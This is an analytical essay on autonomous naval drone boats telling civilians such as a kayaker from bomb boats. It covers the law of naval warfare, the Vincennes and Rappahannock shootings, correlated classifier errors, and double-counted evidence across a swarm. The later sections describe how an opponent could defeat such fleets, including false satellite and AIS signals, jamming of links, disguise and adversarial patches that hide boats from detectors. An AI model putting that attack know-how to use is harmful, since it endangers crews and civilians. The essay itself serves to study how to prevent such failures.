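When there is doubt whether a specially protected vessel is helping the enemy's military action, the San Remo Manual presumes that it isn't. Read literally, that presumption covers only the vessels on the manual's protected list, such as coastal fishing boats, lifeboats and passenger ships carrying civilians. The kayak and ordinary neutral freighters aren't on the list, so their protection comes from the general duty of precaution. This duty requires those who plan, decide on or carry out an attack to do everything feasible to gather information and make sure they attack only military objectives.

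The manual doesn't define "doubt" or "feasible" as a percentage, so a programmer must either choose one or leave the judgement to a person. In the one-in-a-thousand example, a "hostile" report has a 9% chance of being right. It is hard to see how such a report could satisfy the duty by itself when a closer look is possible.

The third fishing boat, the one with the bomb, also breaks the law. Attacking while pretending to be a civilian is *perfidy*, the abuse of an enemy's trust in legal protection. But the prohibition doesn't help a guard decide which boat is pretending, and every disguised attacker makes genuine fishermen look more suspicious. The problem can exist on a national scale. In *China's Maritime Militia*, Kraska and Monti describe a network of Chinese fishing vessels organised to support the navy. The law protects coastal fishing boats unless they are integrated into the enemy's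 naval force, and as Kraska and Monti see it, the militia strategy exploits that distinction. A militia boat and its neighbour from the same harbour may look identical on camera.

*The Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare*, a newer guide from the US Naval War College, reached its second edition in 2025. It is meant to restate existing law without proposing reforms. According to a chapter of the same name on Istanbul University's website, it is more flexible than the San Remo Manual in some areas.

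One such area may be economic targets. *A Map to the Second Edition of the Newport Manual* (Lieber Institute, 2025), by James Kraska, who co-wrote the manual, reports its conclusion that the Nord Stream gas pipelines were lawful targets if Ukraine was behind the 2022 attacks, because the pipelines contributed to Russia's "war-sustaining" effort. The same reasoning might reach a neutral tanker that carries an enemy's oil exports. San Remo gives a narrower example of an effective contribution, which is carrying military materials. Two allied navies could therefore load the same classifier with different target lists and each cite a manual in support.

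The Newport Manual is less permissive about exclusion zones. It concludes that Russia's "Maritime Exclusion Zone" in the Black Sea doesn't release Russia from its duty to spare civilian and neutral vessels there, unless they are military objectives. So a navy can't solve the kayak problem by declaring a zone around its ship and programming the boats to treat everything inside it as hostile.

### Hostile intent

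A guard that suspects a bomb rarely has time to study cargo papers, so it relies on self-defence instead. The US military permits self-defence against a *hostile act*, meaning an attack, or *hostile intent*, meaning signs that an attack is imminent. Crews infer intent from the suspect vessel's course, its speed, and how it responds to warnings.

The kayak can look suspicious on all of these except speed. The paddler probably has no radio switched on, so a call on the usual channel gets no answer, and wind and splashing may drown out a loudhailer. Once the kayak has crossed the patrol line, a boat that turns to intercept it comes from the shore side, so a frightened paddler who flees directly away from the boat heads towards the ship. If the paddler freezes instead, wind or current may carry the kayak the same way. The fleet's software may count this approach as hostile, even though the fleet's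 own manoeuvre caused it.

An unanswered radio warning is weaker evidence of hostility when harmless vessels of that type often fail to answer. Suppose, to use invented figures, that one contact in 1,000 is hostile and that 95% of attackers ignore a radio call. If only 1% of harmless ferries ignore the call, silence from a ferry raises the chance that it is hostile from 0.1% to about 9%. If half of all harmless kayakers can't hear the call, silence from a kayak raises the chance only to about 0.2%. A rule that gives silence the same weight for every contact will therefore overstate the danger from people without radios.

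Several signs can also have the same cause. A helmsman who is looking at his nets or his phone holds his course and speed and misses the warning. Software that treats these signs as independent evidence and multiplies their probabilities may calculate a very high probability that an inattentive man is an attacker, and a sailor may make the same mistake.

The kayak's low speed does give the fleet time to go and look, if the fleet's rules require it to use that time. At 3 knots, the kayak needs more than five minutes to cover 500 metres, whereas a boat at 25 knots needs about 39 seconds.

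### The airliner and the fishing boat

Sailors have made both kinds of mistake that matter here, getting the identity wrong and getting the intention wrong.

On July 3, 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus, for an F-14 fighter and shot it down over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard.

The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, citing the investigation, reports that another American warship saw seven Iranian gunboats speeding towards a Pakistani merchant vessel that morning. The Vincennes sent a helicopter to watch them, the gunboats turned their guns on it, and the Vincennes opened fire. Minutes later the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas. For the next 3 minutes and 45 seconds, one team in the ship's command centre was trying to sink the gunboats while the crew also had to work out what was in the air.

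A sailor did look for the flight in the published schedule, but reported that there was none. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, he missed it partly because the room was dark, the schedule involved a change of time zone, and the flight was late. The captain, Will Rogers, then heard that an Iranian F-14 had taken off and was heading for his ship. At that moment one of his guns jammed. He ordered a hard turn to bring another to bear, and the ship heeled so far that loose objects flew across the command centre.

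According to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, the ship's data tapes show the aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting one transponder code throughout, while people in the command centre reported a different code, associated with Iranian F-14s. The society is not an official source, but its account fits the leaked findings in Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* that sailors under the pressure of combat misread the radar data and passed faulty information to Rogers, who ordered the launch of two missiles.

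The investigators rejected Iran's charge that the crew had shot the airliner down deliberately, and the Pentagon cleared the captain and crew. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that Rogers "never received the clear evidence that he thought he needed" that the aircraft was *not* joining the fight. Crowe was describing a captain under apparent threat who treated doubt as a reason to fire. San Remo, which experts finished six years later, puts the burden of proof on the attacker instead. It exempts civil airliners from attack and presumes in cases of doubt that they aren't helping the enemy.

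The second case is closer to the kayak. On July 16, 2012, a small boat approached the USNS Rappahannock, an American refuelling ship, about 10 miles off Dubai's port of Jebel Ali. The Associated Press (2012) reported that the boat had a white hull about 30 feet long, three outboard motors and no obvious military markings. Fishermen in the region use boats like it, but Iran's Revolutionary Guard also uses small, fast craft in the Gulf. A security team on the ship fired a .50-calibre machine gun at the boat, killing an Indian fisherman and wounding three others.

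According to The National's *US Navy should have been more careful before firing*, the Navy said that the team had given repeated warnings before firing, including laser signals and shots into the water. The fishermen said that there had been no warning. Dubai's police initially found that the boat was on a set course and posed no danger to the ship, according to Firstpost's *Dubai police says boat posed no threat to US Navy vessel* (2012). Both sides could be telling the truth as they knew it, since the fishermen may not have seen a laser in July daylight or known what it meant.

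The Navy's investigators found that the encounter had lasted less than two minutes. They cited the boat's speed, its apparent collision course and its failure to respond to two attempts to warn it away, according to The National's *US Navy sailors used appropriate force in shooting off Dubai*. The boat came within an estimated 23 metres. From this, the investigators concluded that the team had made a "reasonable assessment" that the boat was "demonstrating hostile intent", as quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *U.S. Navy clears sailors in deadly Dubai shooting*. The United States compensated the dead man's family.

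The team could have correctly labelled the boat a "small civilian motorboat" and still have fired. They misjudged what the people in it were going to do, and that mistake didn't violate the Navy's rules. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy releases image of the small motor vessel fired upon* (2012) describes a similar incident five months earlier off southern India, in which two Italian Navy riflemen fired three sets of warning shots at a boat and then allegedly killed two Indian fishermen.

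### Would a machine hold its fire?

People who expect machines to do better can point to the Vincennes. Software doesn't panic when a gun jams, and a drone boat has no crew to protect, so it doesn't need to shoot early. It can wait or move closer to look, and if the other vessel does turn out to carry a bomb, the navy loses only the boat.

Sparrow and Lucas go further and argue that a drone boat may have to take more precautions than a crewed ship. The law requires "all feasible" precautions, and what is feasible has always depended partly on how much danger a crew can reasonably accept. A drone boat has no crew, so it can accept much more danger. It might have to approach a suspicious contact at the risk of its own destruction, or wait for a person's authorisation, since waiting is also a precaution. On the strongest version of this argument, a fully autonomous attack would be unethical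 because the boat has nobody aboard to protect.

They also give two replies. The boat has military value, so a navy could call it unreasonable to sacrifice it, and other people's lives may depend on it. The second reply is a strong one off the busy coast. No one is aboard the five boats, but there are sailors on the ship behind them, and losing a boat while it inspects a decoy would leave a gap in the line protecting it.

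The other camp argues that the difficulty is understanding the situation rather than staying calm. Sparrow and Lucas, writing together in 2016, disagreed over *proportionality*, the weighing of expected harm against military advantage. Sparrow holds that this takes a detailed understanding of how the world works that machines will lack for the foreseeable future. Lucas is less pessimistic, and thinks part of the promise of such weapons is that they might exceed limited human judgement. Machines have since become much better at interpreting scenes and language, which makes it harder to claim flatly that software can't use context. But this progress doesn't show that the computer on a small boat can do so reliably, in seconds, when a paddler appears as only a dozen pixels.

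The two authors do agree that telling lawful from unlawful targets should be easier at sea than on land, since there are fewer civilians and radar and sonar can distinguish many military vessels from civilian ones. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies in the Maritime Environment* (2015) warns against relying on this. Most of the ocean is empty, but its most strategic parts are crowded or contested. Both American cases happened in the Gulf, where warships, fishermen and merchant ships share the water.

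The optimists' best evidence is the Vincennes, where frightened people misread data that had been recorded correctly. Software that simply compared the reported transponder code with the recorded one would have caught a central mistake. But calm people might have been enough to prevent the attack. According to the Iran Chamber Society's account, the crew of another American ship, the USS Sides, judged the aircraft non-hostile seconds before the Vincennes fired its missiles. Software with the wrong flight schedule would also have missed the flight, just as the sailor did.

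The Rappahannock case is much less encouraging for them. Investigators approved the shooting because of the boat's speed, its course and an unanswered warning, all of which software can detect. Software applying the same standard would probably have fired too, perhaps sooner. Fear may have hurried the gunners, but the standard allowed them to fire. Fear can also influence how software behaves, if someone sets its threshold for firing with the attack on the USS Cole in mind.

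An uncrewed escort could have provided more time. If the fishing boat was doing 25 knots (a guess), a drone boat that met it two nautical miles from the ship would have had nearly five minutes to come alongside, match its speed, and show an operator that the men aboard were fishermen going home with their catch. This benefit comes from putting an expendable camera between the ship and an unknown vessel, and it doesn't require letting software decide whether to shoot.

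The sceptics' argument also has a weakness here. The Rappahannock's gunners were human and worked in waters where people fish from boats like that one. Even if they had the relevant context, they killed the fisherman. People need time and a clear view to understand what they are seeing, and someone who has neither may do little better than a rule.

Sparrow and Lucas consider a much simpler rule, which is to program drone boats to attack only targets that are firing weapons. This rule would have spared Flight 655 and the fishermen off Dubai, and it would spare the paddler. But it would also have let through the boat that struck the Cole, because a bomb boat doesn't fire before it explodes. To stop such a boat in time, a drone boat has to act on a prediction that it will attack, and some of those predictions will be wrong.

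Sparrow and Lucas raise the possibility that morality demands perfection in avoiding unnecessary killing, in which case making fewer wrong predictions than the average sailor would not be enough to justify using a machine. They leave the question open and suspect that they disagree with each other about it.

Nobody can tell from these cases how often sailors mistake harmless craft for threats, either. The Vincennes and Rappahannock incidents are well known because people died. The cases don't include a count of the fishing boats that came just as close while a gunner waited ten more seconds and saw the nets. Without that count, there is no false-positive rate for sailors to compare with the one for software. A fair comparison would give sailors and software the same recorded approaches, including harmless ones, at the same speed and with the same information missing.

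## How can boats that each work as designed fail together?

The fleet can attack the kayak even if every boat passes its own test. A fair comparison with sailors would show how one boat's software handles one contact, but off the busy coast, five boats run that software at once, share their results and react to one another's movements.

In *AERoS*, a procedure for assessing the safety of robot swarms, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023) point out that international standards for industrial and service robots cover the individual machine but not hazards that arise from the group. Their example is a public cloakroom where robots fetch and store jackets. One hazard is that the robots block a critical path, which can happen even if none is faulty, since each may correctly stop for the one in front.

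### Five cameras, one classifier

More boats will often make the paddler safer. If one boat sees a distant kayak only from the front, another off to the side may see the whole hull and a moving paddle. *Grounded World Model* (2026) describes a close parallel, in which the software for a simulated robot arm had to find "the yellow object", a banana. In one camera's view the banana looked small, distant and shadowed, and the software narrowly preferred something else. When the researchers averaged that camera's scores with a second camera's, the software picked the banana by a much wider margin.

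Averaging can also hide what one good view shows. In *The Bare Necessities* (2024), often only one or a few viewpoints led an image classifier to the right answer, and both averaging and taking the most common answer did far worse than picking the best view would have. Near-identical views add to the problem. In a toy test in *Correlation-Aware Evidential Fusion for Trusted Multi-View Classification* (2026), adding views that closely matched an existing one made the classifier less accurate on a class that a different view helped to identify. If four boats see a dark shape against the same glare and the fifth sees a paddle, averaging their views may well cause the fleet to miss the paddle.

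Changing the viewpoint doesn't help if the fault is in the software that all five boats share. A *correlated error* is a mistake that several boats make together because they share software, training data or information. If the developers gave the classifier no examples of kayaks, every boat has the same gap in its training data.

Running the same software again doesn't provide an independent check either. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) reports on AI models that had to follow paths in images and list the colours in order, three times per image. When two runs of the same model both failed, they gave the same wrong sequence 42% to 74% of the time, depending on the model, although many wrong sequences were possible.

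A navy could buy classifiers from different suppliers, but this may help less than it seems. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) compared 17 models that answer questions about images. Models tended to get the same questions right, with a correlation of 0.67 within a family of related models and 0.53 between families. By one statistical measure, the 17 models were worth fewer than three independent voters. On 2.5% of the questions in one benchmark, the most accurate model was right but the majority outvoted it.

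Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both found that more capable language models make more similar mistakes. Both papers studied general-purpose models, not naval classifiers, so their figures don't carry over to the five boats. But even if a better classifier made fewer mistakes, more of the boats could share the ones that remain.

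Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a standard formula for how much correlation costs. If *k* sources have normally distributed errors of equal spread, and the correlation between any two is *ρ*, together they are worth

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent sources. With a correlation of 0.5, five boats are worth 1.67 independent boats, and a thousand boats are worth slightly less than two.

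### How many boats must agree?

The fleet's designers have to decide how many boats must label a contact hostile before the fleet may attack it. Under an *any-one rule*, one boat is enough, while under a *majority rule*, three of the five must agree.

Take the classifier from the base-rate example, which flags 99% of hostile craft and 1% of harmless ones. If the boats' errors are independent, the chance that at least one boat flags a harmless contact is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%, so the any-one rule makes the paddler's position nearly five times worse than with a single boat. For the majority rule, the chance is

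$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}(0.01)^k(0.99)^{5-k}$$

which is about 0.001%, or one in 100,000. This is the arithmetic behind Condorcet's jury theorem, which Atasoy Bingöl, Töpfer and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Scalability-Aware Allocation of Swarm Robots*, use to predict how accurately groups of robots vote. The theorem assumes that voters make up their minds independently and that each is right more often than wrong.

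The next table relaxes the first assumption. "A tenth shared" means that a tenth of each boat's errors come from causes that make all five boats err at once, while the rest occur separately in each boat. As before, 100 of 100,000 contacts are hostile.

| Boats' errors | Any one boat: false alarms | Any one boat: reports that are right | Majority: false alarms | Majority: reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
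| Independent | 4,896 | 2% | 1 | 99% |
| A tenth shared | 4,515 | 2% | 101 | 50% |
| Half shared | 2,972 | 3% | 500 | 17% |
| All shared | 999 | 9% | 999 | 9% |

Voting helps a great deal in the first row and not at all in the last. The second row should worry a designer most, because a small overlap that a trial could easily miss raises the majority's false alarms a hundredfold.

In every row, at most one attacker in 100 gets through, because the example gives all five boats a good view. If the boats were so far away that each had only a 40% chance of recognising an attacker, a majority would recognise 32% of attackers, while at least one boat would recognise 92%. This is a strong argument for the any-one rule. The fleet could also use both rules, so that any boat can call for a closer look but an attack needs a majority to agree.

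If the boats run the same classifier, counting each boat's vote separately overstates the weight of their agreement. Bugaud tried giving each family of models a single vote. On the questions where the majority had outvoted the best model, accuracy rose from zero to 26%. But it fell by 1.5 percentage points on a much larger set of questions, where the majority and the best model had both been right. Five boats with the same classifier would share one vote under this scheme, which would discard whatever their different viewpoints add.

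### One report counted several times

Boats can also appear to agree on a label when only one of them has observed the vessel. Suppose boat 1 labels the kayak "attack craft" and sends the label to the others. Boat 2 is behind a ferry and can't see the kayak, so its software adopts the label and broadcasts it as boat 2's own. Boat 3 then receives two reports that both come from boat 1's observation.

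A *likelihood ratio* measures how strong a report is. It compares how often the report occurs when a contact is hostile with how often it occurs when the contact is harmless, which here is 99% against 1%, a ratio of 99. At one hostile contact in 1,000, the odds of hostility start at 1 to 999. If reports are independent, the software multiplies the odds by 99 for each one:

| Times counted | Odds that the kayak is hostile | Probability |
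|---|---|---|
| Once | 99 to 999 | 9% |
| Twice | 9,801 to 999 | 91% |
| Three times | 970,299 to 999 | 99.9% |

The first row is correct in all three cases because nobody has looked at the kayak again. If the fleet may attack above 90%, one relayed message is enough to permit an attack.

The problem gets worse when boats send the same information back and forth. Two vehicles that keep exchanging the same estimate can drive their stated uncertainty towards zero without any new data, an effect that Li (2026), in *State Estimation*, compares to a rumour that becomes "true" through repetition. Suppose two boats each measure the kayak's position with a typical error of 20 metres. If their errors are independent, properly combining the measurements reduces the error to 14 metres. If the boats then keep swapping the combined estimate and treating it as new, the stated error falls to 10 metres,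 then 7, then 5, while the real error stays at 14.

One remedy is to record where each piece of information came from. In *Not All Agreement Counts as Corroboration*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this for robots that work beside people. The system groups all outputs that derive from the same observation, keeps only the weakest support for each option within a group, and adds up the support across groups. When the team copied each output up to eight times, none of the system's 720 decisions per model changed. With this system, boat 2's relayed label would join boat 1's group and add no support.

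However, the records have to be right. Jin and colleagues prove that software can't generally tell copies from separate observations using only the numbers in the reports, so if a message format drops the origin, the error can't be detected later. Separate origins don't guarantee independence either, since two boats' photographs count as two groups even if the same classifier misreads both. By default, the system also gives a group no weight if one expected report in it doesn't arrive, so a message lost at sea could erase good evidence that an attacker is coming.

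Ordinary accuracy tests may not reveal that a fleet is counting the same evidence more than once. In four of 12 tests on handwriting data, counting copies as separate evidence improved two standard measures of how good the probabilities were.

The other remedy is a fusion rule that stays safe when nobody knows how the reports are related. Graf (2026), in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics*, notes that the assumption of independent errors routinely fails in groups of cooperating machines. *Covariance intersection* does without it. For a single measurement, such as the kayak's distance from the ship, the rule combines two estimates with errors σ₁ and σ₂ as

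$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}=\frac{w}{\sigma_1^2}+\frac{1-w}{\sigma_2^2}$$

where *w* lies between 0 and 1. Because the two weights add up to one, two copies count as one estimate. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, recommends conservative fusion of this kind when independence is doubtful, so that a robot's stated uncertainty doesn't fall below its true error.

The rule wastes good information when the two boats really did measure the kayak independently, because it leaves the error at 20 metres when 14 would be justified. Applying the same idea to the labels, with weights that add up to one, gives only a 9% probability that the vessel is hostile after two independent "hostile" reports, although the correct answer is 91%. This protects the paddler when one boat is relaying the other's report, but it also discounts the reports of two boats that have each spotted a real attacker.

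A designer who knows the correlation between the reports can do better than assuming they are either independent or fully correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, Shao and colleagues' formula counts two reports as 1.33 independent ones. If the formula carries over to these labels, the probability of hostility is about 31%. But someone would have to measure the correlation for kayaks in that light and with those cameras.

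Shao and colleagues also tested what happens when designers skip this step and simply tell a system to count each source once. They gave language models six reports from two sources and calculated the correct probability for each case. When the reports were independent given the truth, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly in all 744 cases. This moved their answers further from the correct ones, because the instruction made them discard real evidence.

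### Out-of-date pictures

Suppose boat 1 gets closer, detects the paddle and changes its label from "attack craft" to "kayak". Boat 4 doesn't receive the correction, so it still works as designed but acts on the old label. At 35 knots, it covers about 540 metres in 30 seconds.

Even when no messages are lost, boats that talk only to their neighbours need time to agree. *Test-Time Collaborative Classification over Multi-Agent Networks* (Hu, Kayaalp and Sayed, 2026) studies classifiers that each see one view and repeatedly average their scores with those of their neighbours. If communication stops early, they may be left with different answers. For example, the five boats could be in a line, with a negative score meaning harmless and a positive score meaning hostile. Boat 1 has a clear view and scores the kayak at −7, while the rest score it at +1. The average is below zero, so the fleet as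 a whole correctly rates the kayak as harmless. After one exchange, boat 1 is at −3 and boat 2 at about −1.7, but boats 3, 4 and 5 are still at +1. If the radio fails at that moment, three of the five boats still classify the kayak as hostile.

Boats can also give different objects the same label. *Enhanced Multi-Target Tracking in Dynamic Environments* (2024) describes a common scheme that labels each object with the time a sensor first detected it and a number. If boat 1 first detects the kayak at the same moment that boat 5 first detects a speedboat, both may create "object 1, 14:02". The fleet would then apply a warning about the speedboat to the kayak. Adding the boat's identity to the label fixes this, but the network can still hold two labels for one object, so a single kayak may look like two contacts heading for the ship.

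A fleet also needs accurate information about its own boats. In *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control*, Walton, Kaminer and colleagues (2026) found that some planning models still counted destroyed defenders as repelling attackers, and so overestimated the safety of the ship they were defending. They call this "ghost herding".

Cutting off communication between the boats can't be the answer, because the radio link that spreads boat 1's mistake also carries its correction. Sharing information can also help a fleet make up for lost boats. In *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*, Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026) simulated underwater drones that searched an area while some of them were lost. In one illustration, drones that didn't share information covered only 66% of the area, whereas drones that did could rearrange their search to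 fill the gaps.

### When the chase becomes evidence

When a paddler flees from a drone boat, the software may classify this as hostile, raise the threat score and send the boat closer, which makes the paddler paddle harder. This *escalation loop* can happen even though each step follows the rules.

The error is to judge a frightened paddler by the standards of an undisturbed one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of attackers make a sudden dash at some point, against 10% of harmless boats that nobody is chasing. A dash then has a likelihood ratio of 8. But if a drone boat is bearing down on them, perhaps 70% of harmless paddlers will dash as well, and the ratio is only 1.14. After three rounds of approach and flight, software that uses the first figure has raised the probability of hostility from 0.1% to 34%. With the second figure, it reaches 0.15%. (Both sums treat the three dashes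 as independent, which they aren't.)

Provoking a reaction can sometimes be useful. Walton and colleagues cite research in which defenders moved in ways meant to draw out responses that would reveal an attacking swarm's tactics. But the classifier in that research could only select one of four attack tactics, so it had no category for a neutral vessel.

The fleet can break the loop by ignoring reactions that harmless people would have to its approach. If the contact is slow enough, the boat can instead stop at a distance to see whether the contact's crew calms down.

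### Crowding around the kayak

Suppose each boat follows the sensible rule of investigating the nearest unidentified contact. If the kayak is the only unidentified contact in range, all five boats set off for it, surrounding the paddler and leaving the patrol line empty. With the boats stationed a nautical mile apart, the one from the far end needs about seven minutes at 35 knots to return to its position. The Navy's boats had a version of this weakness in 2014, but by 2016 the group chose one boat to investigate.

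An auction is one way to choose which boat checks a vessel. In a pursuit simulation by Clark and colleagues, the software assigns the nearest pursuer to the most urgent target, then assigns the rest in order of priority. This works as long as the boats have the same information. If boat 4 hasn't received the message that boat 2 is checking a kayak, it goes too, and if each boat's records show that the other was assigned, neither goes.

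Several boats in a small space also have to avoid one another, which can conflict with the pursuit. Under the COLREGs, the international rules for preventing collisions at sea, when two power-driven vessels are crossing, the one with the other on its right must keep clear, usually by turning right and passing behind. If the kayak is on that side, the turn that keeps two drone boats from colliding points one of them at the paddler. The turn also swings the camera, so the software may lose its track just as the boat heads toward the kayak.

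Designers often turn such goals into pushes and pulls. In Clark and colleagues' simulated battle, a target pulls each defender forward, while neighbours that come too close push it away. Nothing pushes defenders away from attackers, which makes sense because defenders are meant to intercept them. If a drone boat with the same design mislabelled the kayak as an attacker, the kayak would become a target, and the boat would also lose the avoidance that might have kept it from running the kayak down.

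Atasoy Bingöl and colleagues measured how collision avoidance can interfere with a group's work, using simulated robots on a tiled floor. The robots had to vote on whether black or white tiles were more common. When two of them came close, they turned on the spot and collected no new samples while turning. Accuracy rose with group size up to about ten robots, then slowly declined beyond 10 to 15. Without physical interference, it kept rising. The group size at which accuracy stops improving depends on how densely the robots are packed, so even five boats may be too many when they are circling one kayak.

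### Emergent behaviour and group size

Nobody programmed the fleet to surround paddlers. Researchers call this *emergent behaviour*, which Clark and colleagues define as behaviour that isn't obvious or easily guessed from the individual parts or their interactions. Each boat still follows its code, and the term mostly describes how hard it is for people to predict what several copies of that code will do together.

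In their simulated battle, forty attackers headed for a ship that forty defenders protected. Both sides had identical weapons. The attackers steered around defenders, while each defender flew towards the average position of the attackers. The attackers therefore spread out and slipped past, the defenders turned to chase them, and the attackers destroyed every defender and the ship. Few people would have predicted this from the two sets of rules, though the cause is plain in hindsight.

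Small changes could also have large effects. As the team added defenders, the share of attackers that survived fell from nearly all to none around a critical number of defenders. When the defenders' weapon range became too short, the attacking force was effectively 10 to 100 times as large, although the formula for the weapons contained no sudden jump. Clark and colleagues stress that these results are about a model, and they haven't checked its dynamics against real drones. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a fleet will behave much the same after it gains or loses a few boats.

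Physical robots are similarly sensitive to group size. *Counterfactual rewards promote collective transport using individually controlled swarm microrobots* (2024) describes microscopic robots that learned to rotate a rod together. They did best in groups of around 35, the size they had trained with. A group of 20 did equally well, but performance fell when the group was more than twice the training size.

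How a larger fleet affects the paddler depends heavily on the attack rule. If any one boat may trigger an attack and errors are independent, a harmless contact that every boat observes has a 4.9% chance of causing a false alarm with five boats, 18% with 20 and about 40% with 50. If an attack requires a majority and half of the errors are shared, false alarms stay at about 500 per 100,000 contacts however many boats the navy adds.

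## What does an opponent add to the danger?

Glare, waves, gaps in the training data and drone boats that copy one another can all lead the fleet to mistake a kayak for an attacker, even when nobody is trying to cause the error. In wartime, an opponent looks for the conditions in which the software makes mistakes, then creates them or waits for them.

An opponent who can choose when to attack makes average error rates misleading. Suppose that in trials, where attackers arrive at random times, the classifier misses 1% of them, and every miss happens when the sun is low behind the contact, which is the case 1% of the time. An opponent who notices this pattern can wait for those conditions and get through every time.

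The harm to civilians often comes from the navy's response to an attack. After an attacker gets through, the commander will be tempted to lower the threshold for calling a contact hostile. In the earlier example, one such change produced ten times as many false reports. An opponent may also want the fleet to kill a fisherman, because the navy would lose support along that coast.

### False and missing signals

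Each boat relies on satellite navigation for its position. If an opponent's false signals shift boat 1's calculated position by 300 metres, its software will also plot the kayak 300 metres off, perhaps on the wrong side of the patrol line. The other boats plot the kayak correctly, so the fleet may record two contacts instead of one.

False AIS signals endanger neutral vessels that use AIS to identify themselves. If an attacker broadcasts a ferry's identity, the fleet detects two vessels with the same name and may treat the real ferry as the impostor. If the fleet then ignores AIS altogether, it loses one of its best sources of evidence that the ferry is neutral.

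Designers can have the software check each sensor against the others. Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025), in *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, tested this on recordings from an uncrewed boat off Plymouth. Their system raises its confidence in a contact when radar, camera and AIS agree on details such as position and size, and lowers it when they don't. The team then added false radar and AIS contacts to the recordings. The table gives the typical error in the confidence score (the root mean square), where 0 is perfect:

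| False contacts | Without cross-checks | With cross-checks |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| Three | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Five | 0.79 | 0.67 |

The checks defeated a single false contact but were far less useful against several, perhaps because several can seem to confirm one another. The defence improved only when the number of false contacts rose from three to five, although Walter and colleagues write that it improved as the number increased.

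Cross-checks can also endanger the kayak. It has no AIS and returns a weak radar echo, so nothing else may confirm a camera detection. Unless the designers make an exception for small craft, the software may treat a real paddler as a false detection, and the drone boat may run the kayak down. Walter and colleagues' system reduces this risk by showing the operator a lower score instead of deleting the contact.

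### Jamming

Lost messages can leave boats with outdated labels even in peacetime. An opponent with a jammer, which drowns out radio signals with noise, can choose which messages the fleet loses and when.

*From Static to Adaptive Defense* (2025), a simulation study of aerial drone swarms, models three kinds of attacker. One keeps hitting the same drone or link, another picks targets at random, and a "greedy" attacker watches the network and picks whatever would cause the most disruption. A fleet of five boats could have 11 links, one between each pair of boats and one to their supervisor. An attacker who picks a link at random has a one in 11 chance of hitting the supervisor's, whereas a greedy attacker may well start with it.

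Under human supervision, a boat that loses its link becomes fully autonomous. Under human approval, it can't attack the paddler, but it can't attack a real bomb boat either, so a navy that expects jamming has a motive to let its boats fire without a link. The Pentagon's PRIME request already asked for boats that could keep operating without one, though it didn't say they should fire.

Jamming also stops civilian vessels from answering radio calls. An unanswered call is evidence that a ferry is hostile only because harmless ferries nearly always answer, so it is no evidence when an opponent jams the channel. With the earlier figures, the chance that a silent ferry is hostile then stays at 0.1%, but software that doesn't account for the jamming still calculates 9% for every ferry it calls.

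### Disguise

Houthi forces have used fishing boats as camouflage in attacks on Red Sea shipping, and some attacking boats carried dummies that made them look crewed, according to *When appearance and motion disagree*. A human shape in a boat is therefore weaker evidence that the boat is harmless, which increases the danger to anyone whose best protection is that a camera can see them paddling.

Training a fleet to expect attackers disguised as fishermen can make it overestimate the danger from real fishing boats. Suppose that 20,000 of 100,000 contacts look like fishing boats, including 50 of the 100 attackers. A vessel that looks like a fishing boat then has a 0.25% chance of being hostile. But to teach the software about disguised attackers, developers may give it a training set in which half of the apparent fishing boats are hostile. If the disguises are perfect, nothing in the images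 separates the two groups, and the software may learn to give every apparent fishing boat a 50% chance of being hostile, which is 200 times too high.

Movement is harder to disguise than appearance. *When appearance and motion disagree* tests a system that compares the vessel type identified by camera with the movement measured by radar. The system flags a vessel that looks like a pleasure boat but approaches the protected site faster than nearly all pleasure boats do. No public recordings of attacking drone boats exist, so each simulated attack began with the real track of a harmless vessel and ended with an invented run at the target.

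The closing-speed check flagged 94–95% of attackers that were disguised as pleasure boats and made direct runs at 15 to 20 knots. A check on speed alone flagged about 12% of them. Together, the two checks also flagged 4.9% of all harmless encounters and 12.3% of those with pleasure boats. Some indirect approaches evaded both checks but made the attacker's journey longer.

If one contact in 1,000 is hostile and the checks flag 94% of attackers, only about 2% of flagged vessels are hostile, and under 1% of flagged pleasure boats are. The paper sensibly recommends using the checks to decide which contacts deserve attention first, not as sufficient grounds for an attack. The kayak, at 3 knots, is below every limit the paper lists, so it is less likely to be flagged than a family hurrying home in a speedboat.

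### Altered images

An opponent can also exploit an image classifier with an *adversarial patch*, a printed pattern that a computer has adjusted step by step until the classifier makes the mistake the opponent wants.

*When appearance and motion disagree* tested digital versions of such patches on pictures of drone boats. When the attacker had full access to the camera's software, or to a related model, the patches hid 18–29% of the boats that the software had otherwise detected. Against a different type of model, they hid 5–8%. Each rate comes from fewer than 40 images, so small differences between the rates are unreliable.

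In 420 attempts, the patches never made the software mistake a hostile boat for a harmless type. That is encouraging, but the study tested only one method of making patches and never put one on a real boat. It also cites work by Shapira, whose patches made software label a car as a bus in more than 90% of digital and physical trials. *Adversarial Patch Attack for Ship Detection via Localized Augmentation* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports patches for overhead ship images that carry over better to other detection models. A shore camera films ships from a different angle, but the result is a reason not to treat 5–8% as an upper limit.

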